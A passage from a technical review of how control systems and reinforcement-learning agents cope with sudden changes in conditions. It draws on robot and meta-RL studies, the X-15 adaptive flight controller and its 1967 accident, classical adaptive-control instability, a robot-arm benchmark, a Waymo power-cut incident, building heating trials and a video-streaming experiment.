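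If its belief is accurate, such a robot never does worse on average than the cautious policy, because it can choose that policy whenever the alternatives look worse. In this example, the fixed policy can therefore do better on average only when the belief is wrong, for example because the robot assumes a constant context or meets a context that its belief leaves out.

### The cost of a mistake

A wrong action may cost more than 1. If the robot earns −m per step in the wrong mode and the cautious policy earns r, adapting is better only if

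L > k(1 + m) / (1 − r).

With r = 0.5, the break-even dwell times are:

| Reward per step in the wrong mode | Break-even dwell time, d = 1 | Break-even dwell time, d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 74 | 820 |
| −10 | 405 | 4,500 |
| −100 | 3,700 | 41,000 |

The threshold also rises when the cautious policy earns more. If it earned 0.9 instead of 0.5, adapting would do better only with a dwell time above about 370 steps for d = 1, even with the original penalty of −1.

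Average reward per step is a poor guide when a mistake can end the run. Suppose each step in the wrong mode carries a 1% risk of a crash, after which the robot earns nothing more. With d = 1 and a reversal every 200 steps, the adapting robot earns 0.82 per step while it is running, well above the cautious robot's 0.5. But it has a 17% chance of crashing after each reversal, so on average it survives about five reversals and earns about 800 in total. A cautious robot that never crashes earns 5,000 over 10,000 steps. Over a run of that length, the adapting robot earns less than the cautious one once the risk exceeds roughly one crash in 900 wrong steps.

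### The price of caution

Adding contexts to U can never improve the best worst-case return, and often lowers it. Suppose all three of the robot's policies get a reward of −0.2 per step when the actuator is jammed, while standing still gets 0 in every context. If U includes a jam, however rare, the robust choice is to stand still, and the robot gives up 0.5 per step whenever its actuator works. If U leaves out the jam, the robot keeps the 0.5, but the guarantee no longer holds when a jam occurs.

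Ajay, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning*, apply the robust objective to the way an agent adapts. Their agent minimises

max E( regret in context c ), with c drawn from q,

where the maximum is over all distributions q within a distance ε of the training distribution. Preparing for a larger ε makes the agent search more widely for the right behaviour, which differs from acting timidly, but the wider search slows it down in familiar contexts.

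Their analysis uses an agent that has to find a hidden goal, and measures regret by the average number of attempts it needs. Suppose there are 100 possible goals, of which training used only 10, and ε is the largest share of goals that may lie outside those 10. The best search for each ε gives:

| Share of new goals prepared for | Share of search outside the training goals | Attempts to find a familiar goal | Attempts to find a new goal |
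|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10 | Never finds it |
| 0.1 | 50% | 20 | 180 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 40 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 100 | 100 |

If 10% of the goals are new, an agent prepared for 10% needs 36 attempts on average, one prepared for 50% needs 48, and one prepared for 90% needs 100. An agent prepared for no change never finds the new goals.

Designers seldom know the right ε, so Ajay and colleagues train several policies, each for a different ε. Their method, DiAMetR, first trains an RL² agent and learns a model that generates new contexts. For each ε, it then alternates between improving the policy and shifting the generated contexts towards those the policy handles badly. After deployment, a bandit algorithm tries the policies and uses the one that gets the most reward more and more often.

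Tests of DiAMetR covered a four-legged robot, a robot navigating in wind, and two robot-arm tasks, with four seeds. In the four-legged robot's navigation task, for example, training goals lay up to 0.5 from the centre and test goals up to 0.7. DiAMetR matched or beat RL², VariBAD and HyperX, a later relative of VariBAD with extra exploration. Its performance declined as the shift grew, but more slowly than theirs, so its lead widened. Choosing a policy after deployment worked better than fixing a medium ε in advance. The policy for the largest ε did badly when the actual shift was small.

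The choice took 250 trials, so the other methods also got 250 trials of further training to keep the comparison fair. For the four-legged robot, each trial was two episodes of 200 steps, so choosing took 100,000 steps. The individual goals could vary over those steps, but the distribution they came from had to stay the same. DiAMetR therefore addresses environments that differ greatly from those in training, but only if the new distribution lasts long enough to make the choice.

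It also depends on what its model can generate. For changes in dynamics, the model generates contexts that differ from familiar ones by an amount added to the next state, as with a steady wind. A reversed actuator doesn't fit this form, because its effect on the next state depends on the command.

### Becoming more cautious after a change

A fixed level of caution costs reward while conditions are stable and may be too low just after they change. Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *BAPR*, vary the level over time. The first version of their method trains several value networks and scores each action by

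Q̄ + βσ,

where Q̄ is the networks' average estimate, σ is their disagreement and β is negative. With β = −2, an action with an estimate of 10 and a disagreement of 1 scores 8. One with an estimate of 9 and a disagreement of 0.2 scores 8.6, so the policy prefers it. When a change detector signals a surprise, the method makes β more negative, then returns it gradually to its base value.

The base value sets the minimum level of caution, so the method can't recover any reward lost to that minimum in calm periods. The formula is also part of the training objective, so a new β affects behaviour only through further weight updates. A change may also produce no disagreement, because networks trained on the same old data can agree on an outdated value. In the experiments, removing the adaptive caution lowered performance by 9%, well within the spread between seeds, so the evidence that the extra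 caution helps is weak.

A later version keeps the name BAPR but drops this mechanism. It handles actuators whose commands can be reversed, with the reversals switching among a few known patterns. The agent has one policy, trained on a single pattern, and a frozen estimator that infers the current pattern from recent movements. If the inferred pattern reverses a joint relative to the training pattern, the agent flips the sign of that joint's command, so it doesn't need a separate policy for each pattern.

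Zhang and Zheng compared it with a fixed policy that received the same amount of training experience, not counting the data used for the estimator. They used ten seeds for Half-Cheetah and five for Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. Reacher's scores are negative, and higher is better.

| Controller | Half-Cheetah, change every 250 steps | Reacher, change every 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sign correction, told the true pattern | 3,422 | −4.5 |
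| Sign correction, inferred pattern | 3,297 | −6.8 |
| One fixed policy for all patterns | 2,287 | −27.1 |

On Half-Cheetah, the estimator typically first identified the new pattern after 3 steps. A dwell time of 250 is far more than four times that delay, so adapting should win. But a recurrent agent that had to learn its own representation of the pattern scored only 2,046, so the ability to adapt was not enough. Sign correction beat the fixed policy with seven of the ten seeds, while the preset criterion for success was eight. It fell short mainly because the underlying policy was sometimes little better than the fixed one.

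Another Reacher test, in which commands could also go to the wrong joint, had a typical delay of 12 steps and a dwell time of 50. These values are close to the break-even point in the actuator example, but sign correction scored −6.4 and the fixed policy scored −25.8. The fixed policy was evidently a much worse compromise than the robot's cautious policy, and a worse fixed policy lowers the break-even point.

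A test on a simulated ant shows the problem with averages. An agent told the true pattern scored 4,511 and the fixed policy scored 2,589, but the informed agent failed the safety criterion for episodes that end early. The researchers therefore did not claim that the method works on the ant.

### Stopping until tests show that the agent is fit

An agent can also stop, or hand over to a backup controller, until it has evidence that it can do its task. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (Nguyen and Huynh, 2026) studies this option for faults that the current task doesn't reveal. For example, a robot may have a weak joint that it isn't using now but will need for its next task. Because its present movements are the same with or without the fault, no amount of passive observation can detect it.

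Their method first sends short pulses to individual actuators to find out whether one has weakened. If it detects a fault, it uses a few more pulses to estimate the actuator's remaining strength G, as a fraction of normal. It then multiplies commands to that actuator by

E(G) / E(G²).

If the robot knows that G is 0.35, it uses a correction factor of about 2.9. If G is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.5, the average is still 0.35, but the uncertainty reduces the factor to 2.4.

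For each possible task, the method predicts the return with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and calculates a lower bound

μ − σ√((1 − α)/α),

where α is the accepted probability that the true return is lower. With α = 10%, the bound is μ − 3σ. The robot does the task only if the bound reaches a required level, 0.85 in the main tests, where 1 is perfect. With a predicted return of 0.95, it goes ahead if σ is 0.02, because the bound is 0.89. If σ is 0.05, the bound is 0.80 and the robot uses the fallback.

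Nguyen and Huynh compared their method with seven other ways of choosing test pulses, all with the same rule for using the fallback. On four simulated robots, their method detected 76% of faults, while the others detected at most 60%. Its average return, including tasks left to the fallback, was 0.94, compared with at most 0.80 for the others.

The certificates were less reliable than intended, with returns falling below the certified bound 15% of the time instead of the target of 10%. On two simulated walkers with fault severities absent from calibration, this rate rose to 27%, even though the robots used the fallback 64% of the time. In an inventory simulation where the supplier delivered only part of each order, the method gave a false ready signal in 4% to 8% of cases, more often than the best alternative. An unfamiliar context can therefore make the fitness test unreliable, as well as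 the policy.

The approach also assumes that a safe state exists. Nguyen and Huynh take the fallback as given, and their certificate doesn't cover it. Each test pulse in their robot simulations starts from a saved reset state. A factory robot arm may be able to return to a rest position before each test, but a drone that loses a motor in flight can't. The tests can also be risky, and the method penalizes each one without setting safety limits.

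The method also needs time to detect a fault. In the main tests, it could send a pulse only once every five rounds, and it took about 15 rounds on average to raise an alarm. It detected 20% of faults when the next task arrived after two opportunities to test, 48% after four, and 69% after six. The method assumes that at most one actuator weakens, that the fault lasts, and that some strength remains, so its model doesn't cover a complete jam or a reversal.

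In the actuator example, suppose the robot detects a reversal after k steps, then stops for n steps of tests that earn no reward. Its average reward is 1 − (2k + n)/L, which beats the cautious policy only if L is greater than 4k + 2n. With d = 1 and 50 steps of tests, the mode has to last more than about 174 steps for adapting to do better, instead of 74 without the tests. Stopping also doesn't reduce the risk during the k steps before the robot detects the change.

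## Evidence from aircraft, robots, vehicles and buildings

An aircraft in flight can't stop for tests, and aircraft were among the first machines to carry controllers that adjusted themselves in use. The branch of engineering behind them, classical adaptive control, ran into fast and unfamiliar changes decades before deep reinforcement learning did. The systems in this section differ in what changes while they run, in whether reinforcement learning produced them, and in the kind of evidence they provide:

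| System | What changes in use | Reinforcement learning? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-15 rocket plane, 1961–1967 | Strength of control corrections | No | Field |
| Rohrs's example, 1983 | Strength of control corrections | No | Mathematics and simulation |
| Six-legged robot, 2018 | Weights or memory of a predictive model | Yes | Laboratory and simulation |
| Four-legged robot, 2021 | Estimate of conditions; weights frozen | Yes | Field and laboratory |
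| Robot arms in LIBERO-MAX, 2026 | Nothing; policies frozen | Mostly imitation of demonstrations | Simulation |
| Waymo's cars, 2025 | Software, through fleet-wide updates | Not part of Waymo's explanation | Field |
| Heat pump in an Indiana house | Model and policy | Yes | Field |
| Underfloor heating in a home | Nothing; policy frozen | Yes | Field |
| Cooling valves in two hotels | Policy, every night, but it only gives advice | Yes | Field data, without control |

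### The X-15's adaptive controller

The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. A B-52 bomber released it at about 45,000 feet. The X-15 then climbed as high as 354,200 feet (108 km) and glided back to land, usually about 12 minutes after release. Near the top of the climb, its control surfaces had almost no air to push against. Lower down, the pressure of the oncoming air reached 1,889 pounds per square foot, so the same movement of the tail had a far stronger effect.

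An automatic system helped the pilot by correcting the plane's rotation. In simplified form, it followed the rule

tail deflection = K × (desired rate of rotation − measured rate).

If K, the gain, is too low, the plane responds sluggishly, and if it is too high, the system overcorrects and the plane oscillates. When thicker air makes the tail ten times as effective, K has to fall to a tenth of its value for the plane to respond as before.

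Two of the three X-15s used fixed gains. The third carried the MH-96, a system from Honeywell that set its own gain, as NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes. The MH-96 didn't measure the air. It raised the gain until the controls were on the verge of oscillating, then lowered it whenever the oscillation exceeded a preset size. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstruct the rule as

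y = |filtered control signal| − threshold,

where the filter passes only the frequencies at which instability appears. The gain falls when y is positive and rises when it is negative.

The system flew 65 times and worked well on most flights. Pilots rated it about the same as the fixed-gain system in thick air and better during re-entry, where it damped the plane's swings before aerodynamic forces built up. Its designers didn't need accurate knowledge of the aerodynamics, and it coped with altered wing tips and a tail panel that an experimental coating had made an inch thicker. But pilots generally didn't notice when electronic components failed, partly because the gain adjusted to compensate.

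The MH-96 relied on oscillation to detect changes in conditions, which could leave its gain too high or too low. The mechanical linkages had some slack, so small movements of the system didn't reach the tail. This could delay detection during re-entry. The gain could stay at its maximum after the air had thickened, because no oscillation appeared until a disturbance took up the slack. The system also treated sharp pilot commands, turbulence and electrical noise as oscillation, and lowered the gain unnecessarily. On one flight, electrical noise degraded the controls so much that the pilot switched to manual thrusters.

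A large command could also saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation, so that the gain rose when it should have fallen. The tail surfaces then swung back and forth as fast as their actuators could move them, about 26 degrees per second. Because the same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, a pitch oscillation could use up all their available movement and leave the pilot no control over roll. NASA describes two flights on which this happened briefly.

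### The fatal flight of November 1967

On 15 November 1967, the MH-96 contributed to an accident that killed the pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, trace the start of the trouble to an experimental probe on the wing, which nobody had tested for high-altitude conditions. The probe's motor began to arc one minute after launch, and the resulting electrical disturbance lasted almost three minutes. Warning lights came on, and the pitch and roll dampers disengaged.

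Adams continued with the planned experiments. He switched his main attitude display to a mode that pilots used only occasionally, but his later steering matched the normal mode better than the one he had selected. The plane's heading was 15 degrees off course by the top of the climb and kept drifting. Ground controllers, who had no display of its heading, told him that he was in "real good shape". The plane entered a spin at 230,000 feet while travelling at five times the speed of sound.

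According to NASA's short biography *Michael J. Adams*, the plane came out of the spin at 118,000 feet, upside down in a steep dive, and Adams still had a good chance of landing. Seven seconds later, according to Barshi and colleagues' timeline, the MH-96 entered a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation. The plane began to break up 17 seconds after that.

The context changed very fast. The plane was losing 160,000 feet of altitude per minute, and at that rate the air density doubles about every six seconds. The gain had to fall almost as quickly, but the oscillation kept the MH-96 from reducing it.

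The accident board concluded that Adams had let the plane go off course because he was distracted, misread his display and possibly had vertigo. It added that the electrical disturbance had degraded the controls and increased his workload, and that the MH-96 had then caused the break-up. Barshi and colleagues agree that the MH-96's oscillations destroyed the plane but put more weight on the organisation around the pilot. They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it when the first malfunctions appeared. The oscillation would probably not have occurred if Adams had disengaged the MH-96 when he took manual control, as he was supposed to. They found no evidence that disorientation affected him during the climb or the experiments. They also note that engineers already knew the system tended to oscillate near maximum gain.

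Dydek and colleagues tested whether a sudden fault could produce a similar sequence. In their simulation, one of the two tail surfaces lost 80% of its effectiveness 80 seconds into the flight. The plane drifted off course, stopped drifting for a time at about 15 degrees, and then entered a spin and a limit cycle. The simulation didn't reproduce the excessive rocking of the wings earlier in the flight, or the recovery from the spin. It shows that such a fault would have been enough to produce a similar sequence, but not that the fault occurred.

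A modern adaptive controller completed the same simulated flight. It adjusts several parameters at once. Its design includes the actuators' limits, so it can avoid adapting to errors that come only from reaching them. Dydek and colleagues conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with this controller. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one simulated fault, particularly since the controller explicitly represents a loss of effectiveness but doesn't cover a misread display or an untested probe.

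### How a stable adaptive controller can become unstable

By the early 1980s, theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable if the controlled system had the form assumed in the proofs. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1983) showed that small departures from this form could make the controllers unstable.

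A simplified version of their best-known example needs only a little algebra. The designer believes that the output y responds to the command u according to

y′ = −y + 2u,

where y′ is the rate of change of y. The controller has to keep y at zero and uses u = −k × y. Under the designer's model, y′ = −(1 + 2k)y, so y returns to zero for every positive gain k, and a higher gain only makes it return faster.

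In the real system, the command first passes through a component that takes a fraction of a second to respond. Including it changes the equation that determines stability to

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458k = 0.

The system is stable only if 31 × 259 is greater than 229 + 458k, so k must stay below about 17.

The standard adaptation rule for this case raises the gain at the rate

k′ = γy²,

where γ sets the speed of adaptation. Since y² is never negative, the gain can only rise. With no disturbances, y soon reaches zero and the gain stops rising. But if a small disturbance keeps the average of y² at 0.01, and γ is 1, the gain climbs from 1 to 17 in 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes. The controller works well until then, and afterwards the output oscillates more and more widely.

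Some commands can cause the same failure without a disturbance. When the command oscillates at about 16 radians per second, the real system's output lags half a cycle behind it and so moves in the opposite direction. The designer's model predicts a lag of only about a quarter of a cycle. The system then behaves like the robot's reversed actuator, and the adaptation rule changes the gains in the wrong direction.

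The environment in this example never changes, but it lies slightly outside the family of systems that the designer considered. The controller adapts in response to every remaining error, including errors that no value of k can remove.

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that the adaptive algorithms of the time were unreliable in practice. Their paper provoked years of debate, and when the journal version appeared (Rohrs et al., 1985), the editor added a commentary by the control theorist Karl Åström.

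In one reply to such examples, *Interactions Between Excitation and Unmodeled Dynamics in Adaptive Control* (1984) argues that the command's persistency of excitation plays a major role. A command is persistently exciting if it varies enough to reveal all of the unknown parameters. When the target is always zero, the data contain little except disturbances, so the controller adapts to those. A more varied command can supply enough information about the parameters to outweigh the drift.

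Excitation doesn't completely remove the problem. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) point out that the earlier theory also relied on a technical property of the system called strict positive realness, which very short lags missing from the model can destroy. They studied slow adaptation, where these lags can cause a type of instability that was new at the time.

Engineers also changed the adaptation rules. A timeline by the IEEE Control Systems Society (2021) places a series of such modifications after Rohrs's example and guaranteed robustness margins from about 2000 onwards. One modification adds a leak:

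k′ = γy² − σk.

With σ = 0.01 and the disturbance above, the gain settles at 1 and never approaches 17. However, the gain also decays when the system is quiet, so the controller slowly loses a good setting. Another option is to cap k. A limit of 10 would be safe here, but the designer has to choose it without knowing the dynamics that the model leaves out.

The later guarantees also hold only under certain conditions. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear systems that don't change over time and whose states the controller can measure. In *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky cover a wider range of flight conditions, but their proof again assumes slow change, because it requires the pilot's commands to vary slowly enough.

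Flight tests have continued too. The US Air Force Test Pilot School validated a more robust adaptive controller from the University of Illinois, according to *X-15 in flight*, a 2016 photograph caption from Edwards Air Force Base. The controller's designers intended it for any aircraft with electronic flight controls.

### Legged robots and drones

Learned controllers for small robots took another approach to fast change, which was to rely only on very recent experience. Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to predict a robot's movements. In one version, the robot takes the last M steps, makes a small weight update,

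θ′ = θ − α∇L(last M steps),

and uses the updated model to plan its next few steps. Here L is the prediction error and α is the step size. It then returns to the original weights θ and repeats the process with newer data. A second version keeps its weights fixed and adapts through a recurrent memory.

Training optimizes the starting weights, θ, so that the model predicts the steps immediately after an update well. The context therefore has to stay constant only for that short stretch, instead of a whole episode. Returning to θ also prevents old evidence from building up, but the robot loses what it learned about earlier contexts.

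Nagabandi and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on a small six-legged robot in the laboratory. The real robot had trained on carpet, styrofoam and turf. It then had to follow paths with a leg missing, on a slope, while pulling a load, or with errors in its position readings. Some of these changes were large, but the physical tests mostly kept one condition for a whole run. Alegre and colleagues' change-detecting agent later outperformed both versions of this meta-learning method in simulation.

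Rapid Motor Adaptation, which Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *RMA*, keeps all its weights fixed after training. It uses domain randomisation in a simulator, where a four-legged robot learns to walk under varied friction, payloads and motor strengths. Training has two stages:

1. The simulator supplies the true conditions, an encoder compresses them into eight numbers z, and the policy learns to choose movements using z.
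2. A second network learns to estimate z from the robot's last half-second of movements and commands, because a real robot can't measure friction or motor strength directly.

On the physical robot, the policy runs 100 times a second and the estimate of z updates about ten times a second. The estimate uses only the last half second of data, so the robot doesn't need to detect a change explicitly. In one test, the robot slipped as it stepped onto an oily surface, then recovered its gait as z changed.

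Outdoors, the robot crossed sand, mud and tall grass without failing in any trial. It succeeded in 80% of trials on piles of cement and pebbles, and in 70% of trials walking down steps on a hiking trail. The simulator had contained no stairs, vegetation or sinking ground, so the policy generalised beyond its training, though it worked less reliably on the steps and piles.

These successes depend on how informative the robot's movements are. A walking robot senses every footfall and takes 50 readings in half a second, so a delay of 18 readings, as in the actuator example, would last less than a fifth of a second. The method also assumes that the eight numbers can describe the new condition and that the policy has a suitable response to it.

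Yadav and colleagues' drone faced a more abrupt change when it released its load in mid-flight, though only in a laboratory test. Streaming learning can adapt to conditions further from those in training, but it needed hundreds of thousands of steps or more in the simulations described earlier.

### Changing the scene while a robot works

Robots that handle objects face a different kind of sudden change, such as someone moving the cup they are reaching for. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how 14 pretrained policies respond to such changes in simulation. Most were vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These models usually learn from recorded demonstrations, and the ones tested did not update their weights during the test.

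Each of the 8,000 test cases has two runs that start identically and use the same actions until the gripper comes close to an object. One run then continues normally, while in the other something changes once and stays changed. There are eight types of change, with 1,000 cases each. Because the two runs share the same history, any difference in success comes from the change.

All 14 policies did worse after a change, losing between 11.0 and 25.7 percentage points. The table shows five of them, with the loss for each group of changes:

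| Policy | Success without change | Success with change | Camera moved or sensor noise | Object or destination moved | New lighting, new look or clutter | Obstacle added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 80.3% | 66.9% | −19.3 | −26.6 | −4.6 | −1.8 |
| π0.5 | 79.7% | 65.7% | −23.1 | −24.2 | −4.2 | −4.2 |
| HiMem-WAM | 73.0% | 57.7% | −13.3 | −39.8 | −4.3 | −3.3 |
| X-VLA | 62.6% | 37.7% | −43.0 | −52.4 | −1.2 | −5.1 |
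| SmolVLA | 26.1% | 15.0% | −16.6 | −21.2 | −3.3 | −2.7 |

The drop in a policy's average success rate doesn't show how many tasks it stopped completing. MolmoAct2 failed 1,336 tasks that it had completed without the change, a fifth of the total, but it also completed 264 that it had previously failed. SmolVLA's success rate fell by the fewest percentage points of all 14 policies, yet it failed 56% of the tasks it could do without the change.

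A sudden change in mid-task combines an unfamiliar condition with an awkward moment. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues repeated the 1,000 camera cases for three policies and moved the camera before the robot's first observation:

| Policy | Original camera | Camera moved at the start | Camera moved in mid-task |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π0.5 | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
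| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

All three did better when the camera moved mid-task than when it had moved from the start. By mid-task, the robot had already used the familiar view to get close to the object. X-VLA's main difficulty was therefore the unfamiliar view, not the timing of the change. Reducing the camera movement to a quarter of its size raised X-VLA's success to 36.0% when the change came at the start and 51.7% when it came mid-task.

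Timing still mattered in individual cases. In 84 cases across the three policies, a policy succeeded both with the original camera and with the camera moved from the start, but failed when the camera moved mid-task. In these cases, the policy could work from the new view, but not from the position it had reached when the view changed. The comparison covered only camera movements, so it doesn't show how much timing contributed to the losses from moving the target, which was the most damaging change for 11 of the 14 policies.

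One possible cause is that these policies plan several movements at a time and carry them out before observing again. For six policies with detailed records, the robot made an average of two to seven outdated movements before its next observation. But observing more often didn't solve the problem. In 18 combinations of policy and observation interval, success was still 11 to 23 percentage points lower with the change than without it. X-VLA's success after a change even rose from 10.8% with an observation every two movements to 39.2% with one every 16. Thirteen of the 84 cases above involved no outdated movements.

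When the researchers cleaned noisy images before passing them to X-VLA, its success after the sensor noise began rose from 40.7% to 47.7% on 300 cases, without retraining. Cleaning the images made a distant context look more familiar, as the distance sensors did in the grid of rooms.

LIBERO-MAX has only one change per run, so it tests recovery from a sudden change but not from changes that come close together (a short dwell time). A robot that needs five seconds to recover could succeed after a single change, but if the target moved every four seconds, it would not recover before the next move.

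### A power cut that affected a whole fleet

On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco. Some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped at junctions and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service that evening.

In a statement a few days later, Waymo said its cars treat an unlit signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers do. A car may also send remote staff a request to confirm its choice. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 unlit signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited too long for an answer. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its service was smaller. It announced an update to give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

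The cars had a rule for unlit signals and usually applied it, so this account doesn't describe a car failing to recognise its context. It was unusual for so many cars to encounter unlit signals on the same day. The account also doesn't attribute the stoppages to reinforcement learning.

In a hypothetical fleet, 1,000 cars share 20 remote staff, who can answer 2,400 requests an hour if each confirmation takes 30 seconds. On a normal day, a car might meet one unlit signal, and the staff can easily keep up. If a power cut makes every car meet six an hour, and half of these encounters lead to a request, 3,000 requests arrive each hour. The queue then grows by 600 an hour, and after one hour a new request waits 15 minutes.

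Tests on one car at a time can't reveal this failure, because requesting help is a reasonable, cautious policy for a single car. The delay depends on how many other cars are requesting help, so the shared fallback fails only when many need it together. The context also changed for the whole fleet at once, so the cars that reached the affected area early had little time to provide experience that could help the rest.

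This kind of system adapts when engineers diagnose a problem and change the software for every car, so an individual car doesn't have to relearn its behaviour on the street. The process takes days or weeks, far longer than a power cut usually lasts, so the update prepares the fleet for the next one.

### Heating and cooling in real buildings

Buildings provide some of the clearest field evidence that reinforcement learning can control a changing physical system. The trials are still few and short. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, found only four earlier peer-reviewed trials in residential settings, with 43 days of testing in total. The table lists them together with their own:

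| Place and year of publication | Days tested | Training | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leuven, Belgium, 2016 | 3 | In the building, over 15 days | Measured baseline | Less solar power sent to the grid at peak times |
| Knoxville, US, 2020 | 5 | Simulator | Simulated baseline | 11–21% lower cost |
| Dübendorf, Switzerland, 2022 | 5 | Simulator | Measured baseline | 27% less energy |
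| Dübendorf, Switzerland, 2025 | 30 | Simulator | Measured baseline | 26–32% less energy |
| Indiana, US | 30 | Past data from the house | Constant temperature setting | 20.9% less energy |

In the Indiana trial, a learning controller set the thermostat of an occupied house with a heat pump for one month. It learned a model of the house and a policy from past data, then kept adapting. For another month, the house used model predictive control (MPC), which plans ahead using a fixed model that engineers had fitted in advance.

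After adjustment for the weather, MPC used 18.1% less heat-pump energy than a constant temperature setting, and the learning controller used 20.9% less. The 95% confidence intervals were wide (4.4% to 30.9% for MPC and 2.6% to 38.3% for the learning controller), so the trial doesn't show which saves more. The learning controller also kept the house cooler, which may account for some of its saving. MPC kept the house acceptably comfortable, but the occupants reported discomfort three times under the learning controller, once while it was first adapting and twice midway through the month.

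The learning controller's advantage was in setup labour, which Mulayim and colleagues estimate at about six working days for another house, compared with nine for MPC. But the learning algorithm they first chose had proved unworkable in the original house, and they had to modify it substantially.

A frozen policy has also worked in an occupied home. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that was trained in a detailed simulation of one house, then installed in that house without further learning. For part of one heating season, it adjusted the water temperature and floor valves and kept the rooms within the set comfort limits.

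*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns in a real hotel but has not yet controlled its cooling. It recommends valve positions for 104 cooling units, but the existing controller still operates the valves, so the system's effect on comfort and energy use has not been measured. The first version trained in a simulator built from the hotel's records, which sometimes confused cause and effect. Valves tend to be open when rooms are hot, so the simulator could learn that opening a valve makes a room hot. The second version drops the simulator and learns every night from recorded events. Each new policy stays close to the one already in use and must pass several checks before replacing it.

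### Whether slow temperatures explain the results

Temperature changes slowly enough to give a controller time. A simple model of a room is

C × dT/dt = (T_out − T)/R + heat supplied,

where T is the indoor temperature, T_out the outdoor temperature, C the heat that the building stores per degree, and R its resistance to heat loss. Take a house that stores 10 kilowatt-hours per degree and loses 200 watts for each degree of difference from outdoors. If it is 20 °C warmer inside and the heating fails, the temperature at first falls by only 0.4 °C an hour. With one reading every five minutes, a detector that needs 18 readings would take 90 minutes, and the house would cool by about 0.6 °C. The X-15 broke up 17 seconds after its oscillation began.

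Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026) note in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* that temperature and carbon dioxide change slowly, which leaves several minutes for computation between control actions. Slow dynamics also allow safety limits so strict that a drone couldn't fly with them. The hotel system can move a valve by at most ten percentage points every five minutes, so fully opening a closed valve takes 50 minutes.

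Slowness also has disadvantages. Manjavacas and colleagues point out that underfloor heating often overheats a room or responds late, because a warm floor keeps giving off heat after the valve closes. The controller has to wait to see the effect of each action, which resembles the problem of delayed rewards.

Building controllers also gather experience slowly. A controller that makes one decision every five minutes takes only 8,640 steps in a month. At that rate, the 1.5 million steps that the simulated four-legged robot was given to adapt to a jammed leg would take more than 14 years. This is why the building controllers rely on physical models, simulators and past records, and why the discomfort in Indiana during the first phase of adaptation matters. A long dwell time helps only if the agent can learn a new policy from little data.

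Slow dynamics are therefore a plausible reason for the good results, but none of these trials isolates their effect. Isolating it would require testing the same controller under the same disturbances in buildings that store different amounts of heat.

The trials provide even less evidence about abrupt changes. Mulayim and colleagues' summary of the five residential trials lists energy use, cost, solar power and comfort as objectives, but not recovery from a staged fault or a sudden change in occupancy. No trial in the table lasted longer than 30 days, so none covered all the seasons. Weather varies within a month, but a controller trained on past data or in a simulator has usually encountered similar weather before.

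Abrupt failures occur in practice. Mulayim and colleagues cite a comparison in a commercial test building where the controllers often failed because of communication errors between software systems, not because of the control algorithms. A lost connection can cut off readings or commands within a single step, however slowly the room's temperature changes.

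## Evidence from networks, marketplaces and software services

Operators of online services can measure the benefit of learning during deployment far more precisely than building operators can. Cursor, which makes a code editor, handles more than 400 million requests a day for code suggestions. A building controller that acts every five minutes would need about 3,800 years to make that many decisions. With that much traffic, an operator can randomly assign users to different algorithms, and it often learns within minutes how a decision turned out. Most mistakes also do little harm and are easy to reverse, such as a brief pause in a video or a code suggestion that the programmer ignores.

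### A randomised trial of video streaming

A streaming service cuts each video into chunks a few seconds long and stores every chunk at several levels of compression. A controller chooses the level for each chunk. Higher-quality chunks are usually larger, and the video stalls if a chunk arrives too late. The future speed of the viewer's connection is unknown and can change from one chunk to the next.

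In *Learning in situ*, Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020) compared five controllers on Puffer, a free website they built to stream live television. Puffer assigned each viewing session to a controller at random, and viewers didn't know which one they had. The main experiment ran for about eight months in 2019 and covered 637,189 streams, or 13.1 years of viewing.

One of the controllers, Pensieve, is a neural network that learned by reinforcement learning in a simulator, using recorded connection speeds. The simplest, BBA, follows a fixed rule based on how much video is already waiting in the viewer's buffer. Fugu plans several chunks ahead, with a neural network that predicts how long each chunk will take to arrive. The table gives the results, with picture quality measured in decibels by similarity to the original:

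| Controller | Time stalled | Picture quality | Average visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | 0.13% | 16.64 | 33.6 minutes |
| Planning with recent average speed | 0.22% | 16.61 | 30.8 minutes |
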